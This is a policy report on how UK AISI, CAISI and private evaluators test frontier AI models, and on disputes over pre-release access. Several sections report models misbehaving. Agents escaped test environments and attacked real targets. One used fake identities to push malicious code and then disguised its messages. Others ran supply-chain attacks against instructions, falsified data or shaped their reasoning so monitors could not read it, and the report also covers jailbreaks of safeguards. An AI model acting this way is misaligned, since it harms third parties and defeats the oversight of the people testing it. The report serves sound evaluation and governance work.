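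The practical loss so far looks small, because the network was always strongest on method. Politics has divided governments more than the new name has. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, with 20 other signatories and the EU's support, for an international body to monitor AI safety, while the Trump administration opposes international rules. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aims also include safety. Small institutes may soon have to decide which of these bodies their few specialists should spend time on.

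### What a small institute can do without matching a lab

Small institutes can do useful work without testing the newest models to their limits. They can test how systems behave in their countries' languages and under their countries' laws, run published tests on open-weight models, and explain to their ministers what a British or American finding means. Even a team of ten can do this, and no lab is likely to do it for every country.

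They can also examine systems that governments already use, where the main obstacle is access, not compute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children. But the event it predicted, separation from the family, affected only about 3 children in 1,000, and at the threshold that triggered alerts the system missed roughly one in four of those children. A few statisticians with access to the data could find that. The audit never led to a public correction because the bodies that commissioned it did not publish it. The two researchers also found fixable problems in each of thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in showing that audits are useful,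 but the child-welfare figures do not depend on their opinion.

Small size matters most when an institute has to rule out a dangerous ability, because a weak team's failure to elicit the ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A small institute therefore has to rely on UK AISI or the lab for such claims, even if it takes part in joint exercises with open-weight models.

The EU could get round the problem by making the companies do more of the work. Delescluse argues that the Commission has ways to make them use the most advanced methods for evaluating their models, which would move the EU closer to the FDA's approach to medical devices. Commission officials would still have to recognise when a company has done a poor job of eliciting its model's capabilities. That takes experienced testers, though fewer than if the officials ran every test themselves. The Swiss think tank Pour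 Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare, about four times as many as the safety unit has.

The AI Office also wants to see more of the companies' own testing. It has invited outside experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the models with the greatest risks (the European Commission's *Call for participants*). The phrase usually means that independent testers work inside the developer, using its tools and working alongside its staff. If the office can make companies accept such testers, it will need less compute and elicitation skill of its own. It will still have to find people whom both sides trust, and UK AISI and CAISI want to hire the same people.

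## Has the institutes' testing matched or added to what the labs found themselves?

UK AISI's hacking tests have largely confirmed what the labs said about their strongest models. In September 2026 the institute also found a fault in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the company's own tests had missed. The public usually learns the results within a month of a model's release, and the lab sees them earlier. CAISI's work is harder to judge because its publications are mostly about Chinese models.

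### Checking what the labs say about hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, but most of them could not try the model. UK AISI had access and published its findings on 13 April.

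AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from capture-the-flag tasks and simulated network attacks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers there, so the test provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

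These results supported Anthropic's claim of a big advance but narrowed it. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress. With so few attempts, chance alone would give the newer version a lead that large about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence because no model had completed it before.

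Small differences between labs deserve the same caution. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, perhaps on a slightly different set of tasks. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than GPT-5.5's lead, so the models were about level.

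Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers much more than UK AISI's April post, which deals only with what the model could do when told to attack. The card's contents list includes biological and chemical weapons, autonomy and testing by outsiders as well as hacking. It also describes how the model behaved, so the lab was ahead of UK AISI there. According to Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic recorded earlier versions taking reckless and unauthorised actions to complete their tasks. One escaped a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites.

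The institute gets early access to competing labs' models, so it can measure progress across the field better than any lab could on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. It shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

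### A harder test that lasted less time than planned

By spring 2026 the best models were beating AISI's simulated networks, so the institute spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research, and software that detects intruders. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helped review its security design. Unlike in the earlier networks, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

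AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardest cybersecurity test, a hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

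This is the closest the institute has come to reproducing a lab's judgement with its own test. In September OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report on the institute's statement.

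AISI disclosed that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. It called this an unintended "position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the improvement between generations looks real. How the Astra models would do from outside the network is unknown until AISI repeats the test. The network also had no security staff watching it, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work in the simulation.

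### Where UK AISI and OpenAI disagreed

The best example of an institute adding to a lab's own findings concerns whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of its task. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and said in the system card that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries.

OpenAI had good evidence for this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it built a test that combined very hard hacking problems with a shortcut through a system the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol substantially attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour.

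In a different test, UK AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not touch any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made honest contributions first to win trust. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly in the instructions, Astra went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

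Those figures appeared in OpenAI's card on the day of release, but the company's account of the UK test gave no comparison with the older model. AISI published one in its own post on 28 September. Astra completed a supply chain attack (an attack through software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The difference between the post's 29.2% and the card's 12% is unexplained, and the two figures may come from different sets of runs. On this behaviour, at least, the newer model did worse than the older one, the reverse of what OpenAI's tests had found.

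Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI says that it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and that this may have taught Astra to avoid a nearby shortcut without teaching it to leave strangers on the internet alone. The difference could also come from the simulation. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in it. AISI said the result would be much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes nothing is real, but added that other labs' models had wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them.

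OpenAI's tests have the same weakness. When OpenAI replayed staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A good score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to say that finding no failures in its tests does not show the model is reliable elsewhere.

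OpenAI and UK AISI also both found evidence that Astra could be harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. This method fails if a model can control that text or manage without it. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for Sol, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found a similar rise in control on its own tests and cited the institute's time estimate in its discussion of monitoring.

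### Weaknesses in the labs' safeguards

UK AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards are improving. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", which works on a wide range of forbidden requests, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

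The government's release did not say which labs' systems these were or whether the companies had closed the gaps. The labs have said more themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company also received more than a dozen reports from UK AISI about its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said it restructured part of its defences because of a universal jailbreak the institutes found. AISI described these collaborations as voluntary and continuing.

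These findings add to the labs' own work, because the labs had missed them in products they had already tested. Findings of this kind are also the easiest for a small team to make, which may be why they include CAISI's most useful known contribution to an American lab.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do what took experts several hours, the improvement in the December figures offers less protection than it seems to. The institute's Control Red Team has since moved on to attacking the monitoring systems that labs use internally.

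### Did the results come in time?

The table shows how long after a model's release or announcement the public could read what an institute had found.

| Model | Release or announcement | Institute's findings | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (UK and US) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| OpenAI o1 (UK and US) | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (UK) | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 |
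| Claude Mythos Preview (UK) | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (UK) | 3 September 2026 | Summary in OpenAI's card the same day; own post 28 September | 0 and 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (UK) | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 |

The lab learns the results sooner. The institutes did the first two tests before release, and OpenAI had the institute's main findings on Astra in time to include them in the card. OpenAI told reporters that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. TRT Haber also reports that the Prime Minister saw the Zero Energy findings before the public did.

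The delay mostly affects customers and outside researchers. It mattered for Zero Energy because the model had been on sale for two weeks before the NCSC warned British organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested.

The short time before a launch also limits what the institute can find. UK AISI did not manage to test how well Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent, which is the situation that matters most, and said that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis. The results reach the labs in time to fix a bug or add a paragraph to the card, but no lab seems to have said publicly that an institute's finding made it delay a release.

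### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026 UK AISI caused a security incident of its own while comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. To see the models' full ability, the institute had turned off the labs' filters against hacking. The models could also use the internet to download tools, as was then normal.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35.

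In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found these messages and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that Sol used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public.

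AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped everything within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm. But nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so staff detected the activity only after three days, through general security monitoring. AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

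It gave several causes. The task was very hard, and mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they had to go beyond its limits to solve it. Nobody had told the agents to keep to the simulated network when they used the internet. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The developer and blogger Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. Because the filters were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

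The institute had reason to know better. In March it had published a test of whether agents can escape their restricted environments. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own restricted environments had worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. On 21 July, four days before the first action, it reported that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations.

The labs and a private tester made similar mistakes in the same year:

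| Tester | What went wrong | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation | Breached Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A setup error left an outside company's test environment online | Entered the systems of three organisations |
| Irregular, testing OpenAI's models | A setup error left the test online, and a made-up target had the same name as a real website | Exploited the real website and used its login details |
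| UK AISI | Internet access was on by choice, without live monitoring | 19 actions, including the attempt to insert malicious code |

OpenAI says incidents involving other labs also happened in Irregular's environment, so Anthropic's case and Irregular's may have had the same cause. UK AISI's containment record is no worse than the labs', and its incident seems to have done less damage than theirs. But the institute was not careful enough itself, even though it had set out to check whether the labs were being careful. Its skill at getting the most out of a model, which is scarce and which it has worked hard to acquire, made the incident more likely.

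AISI responded well afterwards. Within about a week it published the details, told the affected people and asked METR to review the incident. It has since said that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it has added live monitoring. Anthropic told Axios that the case showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Within about five weeks, AISI had also built the simulated supply chain attack, based on cases like its own, that exposed Astra's behaviour.

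### What CAISI has published

In its largest published assessment, released in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

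The security findings are useful to companies choosing a model, and an independent body was well placed to produce them. The presentation was weaker, because Lutnick announced the results as proof of American dominance, which made the centre look like a participant in the competition it was measuring. The finding that an American model was 35% cheaper depended on which models and benchmarks CAISI chose. The American models ran mainly on their makers' own servers, so part of the gap in safeguards may come from how the companies offer their models.

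UK AISI's tests of Chinese models are a partial check on the direction of CAISI's findings, and they also show a gap with the best closed models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which CAISI has also assessed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro were only months behind the best closed models at hacking, though further behind on The Last Ones. AISI warned that the result could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In 2026 the two institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and concluded that it trails the leading American closed models at hacking.

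This work shows that CAISI can test open models competently, but it is little evidence of whether CAISI can test an American lab's model as well as the lab itself can. The best public evidence of that comes from CAISI's joint tests with the British institute in 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of a public set of 40 hacking challenges and the best earlier model solved 35%. CAISI has since continued to test American models before release, but most of the results remain secret because the White House halted publication.

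### What smaller evaluators do

METR has no government budget and doesn't accept payment from the labs for its evaluations. It still shaped how the institutes measure progress, because the time horizon that UK AISI uses for hacking tasks follows METR's method. In August 2025, METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the day the model was released, sooner than the institutes usually do. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, and judged the model unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR examined.

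Other private testers can do useful work in a few days. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had three days with Astra before release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. This supports OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better, though the institute's supply chain result is a case where it does not. Apollo gave its results little weight because, in up to half of the samples, Astra's output included a suspicion that it was being tested.

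Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability for OpenAI, tested Astra against current, off-the-shelf software with no planted weakness. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, describes large gains at the three lower levels of difficulty, but the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Anyone who read only UK AISI's Zero Energy results, where every completed run succeeded, might miss that the model still could not do some hacking tasks.

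METR and Apollo compare well with the institutes in output per person, but they would find it hard to match UK AISI's range, which covers hacking, biology, safeguards, deception and monitoring at once, or its work with the intelligence services. The NCSC helped make the Zero Energy test realistic in a way that a charity would have struggled to buy, and on the same day it issued a public warning that included advice for companies on what to do about the result. For a single question about one model, though, a government could get an answer of similar quality from METR or Apollo for much less money.

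### Inspect, the tool the labs took up

UK AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, evaluation software it made available for free in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them (its prompts, its tools, how often it may retry), and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect runs the model in a restricted environment and records every step, so others can read what happened or run the same test on a different model.

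This makes reproduction much easier. When a lab and an institute report different scores, the cause is often the software around the model. If both use Inspect, a government tool, they can exchange tests and compare the logs line by line. Google DeepMind's researchers have released some of their dangerous-capability tests in Inspect's format, and METR moved its time horizon tests from its own software to Inspect. Anthropic built Petri, a tool that audits models for bad behaviour, on top of Inspect. UK AISI then used a version of Petri for its simulated attack tests on OpenAI's Astra, which helped it find a fault in the model.

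UK AISI has since added tools for isolating agents, reading transcripts, running experiments on controlling AI and deciding when a test has run for long enough. One drawback of sharing tools is that a bug in Inspect could distort the results of both labs and institutes, and comparing them would not reveal it. Using Inspect also doesn't commit a lab to running the institute's tests or accepting its conclusions. Still, the labs' adoption of Inspect suggests they think well of it, since they could easily write their own software.

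### What the institutes don't publish

All of these judgements rest on results that the institutes or the labs chose to release. For example, in UK AISI's list of posts, which ran to late October 2026, the closed models named in the titles of test reports all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind appears only as a partner. The institute may well have tested Google's models and kept the results private, or let Google describe them.

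The published record probably overstates how often the institute discovers something new, because tests that find nothing make less interesting posts. But it may also omit some of the institute's best work, since findings on biological weapons are the most sensitive and the least likely to be published. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to be gentle in public with labs that cooperate.

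The record gives some grounds for trust. UK AISI disclosed its own July incident, the router mistake in Zero Energy and a result about Astra that contradicted OpenAI's main claim. An institute that wanted only to please the labs and look competent would have withheld all three. METR's GPT-5 report set a useful standard by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve the text. Readers don't know whether the labs have similar rights over the institutes' posts.

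Medicine had a similar problem when drug companies published their successful trials but not their failed ones. Regulators and journals responded by requiring companies to register each trial before it began, so that anyone could see which results were missing. An institute could similarly list every model it tests, with the dates and the dangers covered, and omit any secret results. This would cost almost nothing, but the labs would have to agree to make public which of their unreleased models the government had tested.

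## What can the institutes do when a lab or another government withholds a model?

Under current law, neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model. If a lab refuses, the institute can only negotiate, test whatever is on public sale, or ask an ally for its results. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Anonymous officials then told reporters that the White House had asked American labs to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them.

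### What the access agreements cover

UK AISI's access rests on voluntary agreements. At the institute's launch in 2023, the UK government promised tests "before and after" release and said that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with it. There seems to be no public, signed undertaking from that time in which a named lab promised to submit every new model, so it is unclear whether a lab that refuses is breaking a promise or turning down an invitation. In 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee treated refusal as a broken promise. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, they found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and they urged the next government to name any that had refused.

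Labs that cooperate give the institutes more access than customers get. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described voluntary work with UK AISI and CAISI on their safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI had reported a few weeks earlier that developers were giving it deep access to their systems. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026.

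The government will not say which models these were. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government could not give a running commentary because of commercial and security sensitivities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often labs refuse access, and Mythos 5.1 may just be the first refusal that newspapers have reported.

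Even a willing lab does not usually share its training data or methods. It also need not share models it uses only in-house, because pre-deployment access starts from a planned release. But a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Companies also tend to show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full record. UK AISI must have read some of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, since it reported that the model often suspected its surroundings were fake, but neither institute has publicly claimed a general right to such records.

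Wider access to a model gives thieves more chances to steal or copy it, and details of its training would help the lab's competitors. These are good reasons for a lab not to send weights to an outside body, but weaker reasons to withhold reasoning records, which a tester could read on the lab's premises.

### The dispute of September 2026

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the US government had already restricted foreign access that June by imposing temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and it lifted those on Fable 5 in July. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July, so either it had an exemption or the controls on that model had also ended.

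Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. It said it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and would work with the US government on wider access (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper also said British officials feared that US companies were turning protectionist.

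IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. That fits the record better than the Financial Times's broader claim that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with what MPs found in 2024.

The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Andy Burnham answered that AI was both a danger to national security and a possible source of protection. He did not address the missing model. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

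*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a letter from Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic "made clear" at the time of release that no organisation outside the US had the model. He also wrote that the institute was in daily contact with the company. He was relaying Anthropic's account of who had the model, and he did not say why the company had excluded organisations outside the US.

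Politico offered a reason on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, who said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly also among the officials who stopped CAISI from publishing. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

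The claim that the White House made this request comes only from three unnamed people. Neither company has confirmed it, and the British government's statement neither confirmed nor denied it. Anthropic and de Zoete have said on the record that Mythos 5.1 stayed in the United States. Anthropic's promise to coordinate with the US government makes the anonymous account plausible, but nobody has shown when the request came or that it caused Anthropic's decision.

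The senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested Astra before that model's release three weeks earlier. Either the policy had exceptions, or the US finished with Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release.

If US agencies review a model first and share it later, UK AISI could miss the chance to test it before release even if no one refuses it access. The June executive order gives US agencies up to 30 days with a model before release, and UK AISI needs two to four weeks for its first two tiers of tests. If UK AISI can start only when the US agencies finish, a lab would have to hand over its model about six to eight weeks before launch, and few companies would want to wait that long.

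### What changed in October and November

On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced at Imperial College London that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). He said ministers had worked for weeks with the US government and the labs to "retain" access, both at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

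The Telegraph had already reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan himself confirmed less. The only model he named as under test, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, and Politico's sources had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access in general, he predicted that "we will be able to test" the newest models and said he was very confident of this. He added that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, The Indian Express notes, so it is also unclear how much access there was to restore.

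The best evidence that the institute kept its access to OpenAI's models is that it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. There seems to be no public statement on whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. At the end of November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI abilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much stronger systems.

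The access dispute does not come up in the published quotations, but the warning is relevant to it. If the danger comes from models that build other models inside a lab, a test a few weeks before release is too late. The institute would need access to systems that the company may never sell, and the current agreements are not known to cover them.

### Working without the model

An institute denied access to a model can still do some useful work. Without Mythos 5.1, UK AISI could study Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on the same day. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, though, so it would show more of what an attacker might do with the technology. Open-weight models are available to everyone, but they were four to seven months behind at hacking in 2026. UK AISI could also ask CAISI to run its tests on Mythos 5.1, but CAISI has about a quarter of UK AISI's technical staff, and the White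 House decides what it may publish.

None of this lets the institute check a lab's claims about the model that customers are about to use. UK AISI, the best-staffed institute in the world, had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and a suite of tests ready to run. These did not help it test Mythos 5.1 in September, because it needed permission from the company and, if the anonymous officials are right, from a foreign government as well.

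Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects permission to become harder to get. According to The Next Web, he called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so safety suffers if only the Americans test. The OpenAI tests in November suggest McBride's forecast has not come true yet.

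### Three ways to get past a refusal

Governments, labs and campaigners have proposed three changes to the voluntary system. The last column below shows how each would apply to the September 2026 case.

| Arrangement | What testers could see | Who can end it | Would it have given UK AISI Mythos 5.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement (UK and US now) | Finished models, sometimes without safeguards | The lab, or its government | It did not |
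| Legal power to demand access (EU) | Models on the market, documents, staff interviews | Legislators or courts | Probably not, because Anthropic offered the model only in the US |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly internal models, training and reasoning records | The lab, unless a law or contract protects them | No, but testers inside Anthropic could have examined it |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the lab | No, though Britain could have read a published audit |

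The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026 and can fine companies that refuse. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that depends on labs volunteering "has no teeth". A legal duty would also be fairer to the labs that cooperate, since under voluntary testing they bear the cost while others can refuse without penalty.

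A country's law reaches only companies that want to sell there. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, so it had no European sales of that model to protect. Bloomberg reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks but still had no access to 5.1. The AI Act also generally does not cover testing before release.

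A British law would have less influence on labs than the European one, because Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy. A lab that disliked the terms could launch late in Britain or not at all. Meta did this in the EU in 2024, when it withheld a model that handles images as well as text and blamed the regulatory environment. And if the US government forbids an export that British law requires, a company cannot obey both governments.

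**Embedded evaluators** are independent testers who work inside a lab. Anthropic had already promised an outside evaluator "wide-ranging access" when the Mythos 5.1 story broke, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

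The case for embedding is that it addresses the main gaps in pre-release testing. An embedded evaluator can start months before launch, watch a model during training, read its full reasoning and examine systems that the lab never sells. Nothing valuable has to leave the premises, which removes much of the labs' security objection.

The argument against placing evaluators inside a lab is that the lab controls their access. Amodei and Altman have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but their companies can limit what the evaluators see and can stop using them, the Associated Press reported. Evaluators who work alongside a lab's engineers may also come to share the engineers' views.

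Nuclear regulation shows how a government can strengthen such an arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American plants since the late 1970s. Operators can't choose or remove them, and the commission normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff. The labs have pledged to host evaluators, but without these protections. A government could add the protections by law or contract, for example by letting the institute choose the evaluators and receive their reports directly.

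Washington wants the first look at American models, so it is unlikely to let British civil servants watch them being trained. The places would probably go to American non-profits instead. That would make the models safer, but it would not give British ministers their own source of information.

**Outside auditors.** An auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules but doesn't do most of the testing. Auditing therefore takes fewer scarce specialists than testing, and the company can pay for it. President Trump's voluntary pact with leading AI companies, signed at the end of September, provides for outside auditors. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance with the pact.

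The obvious weakness of having labs pay their outside evaluators is the conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen had the same conflict when it approved the accounts of Enron, which also paid it large fees for other work. In 2002 Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but it created a public board to inspect them, restricted the other services they could sell to clients, and made the lead partner on each audit rotate. An AI institute could act as that kind of board, setting the tests and deciding who is competent to run them. It would then need far less access to unreleased models than it does now.

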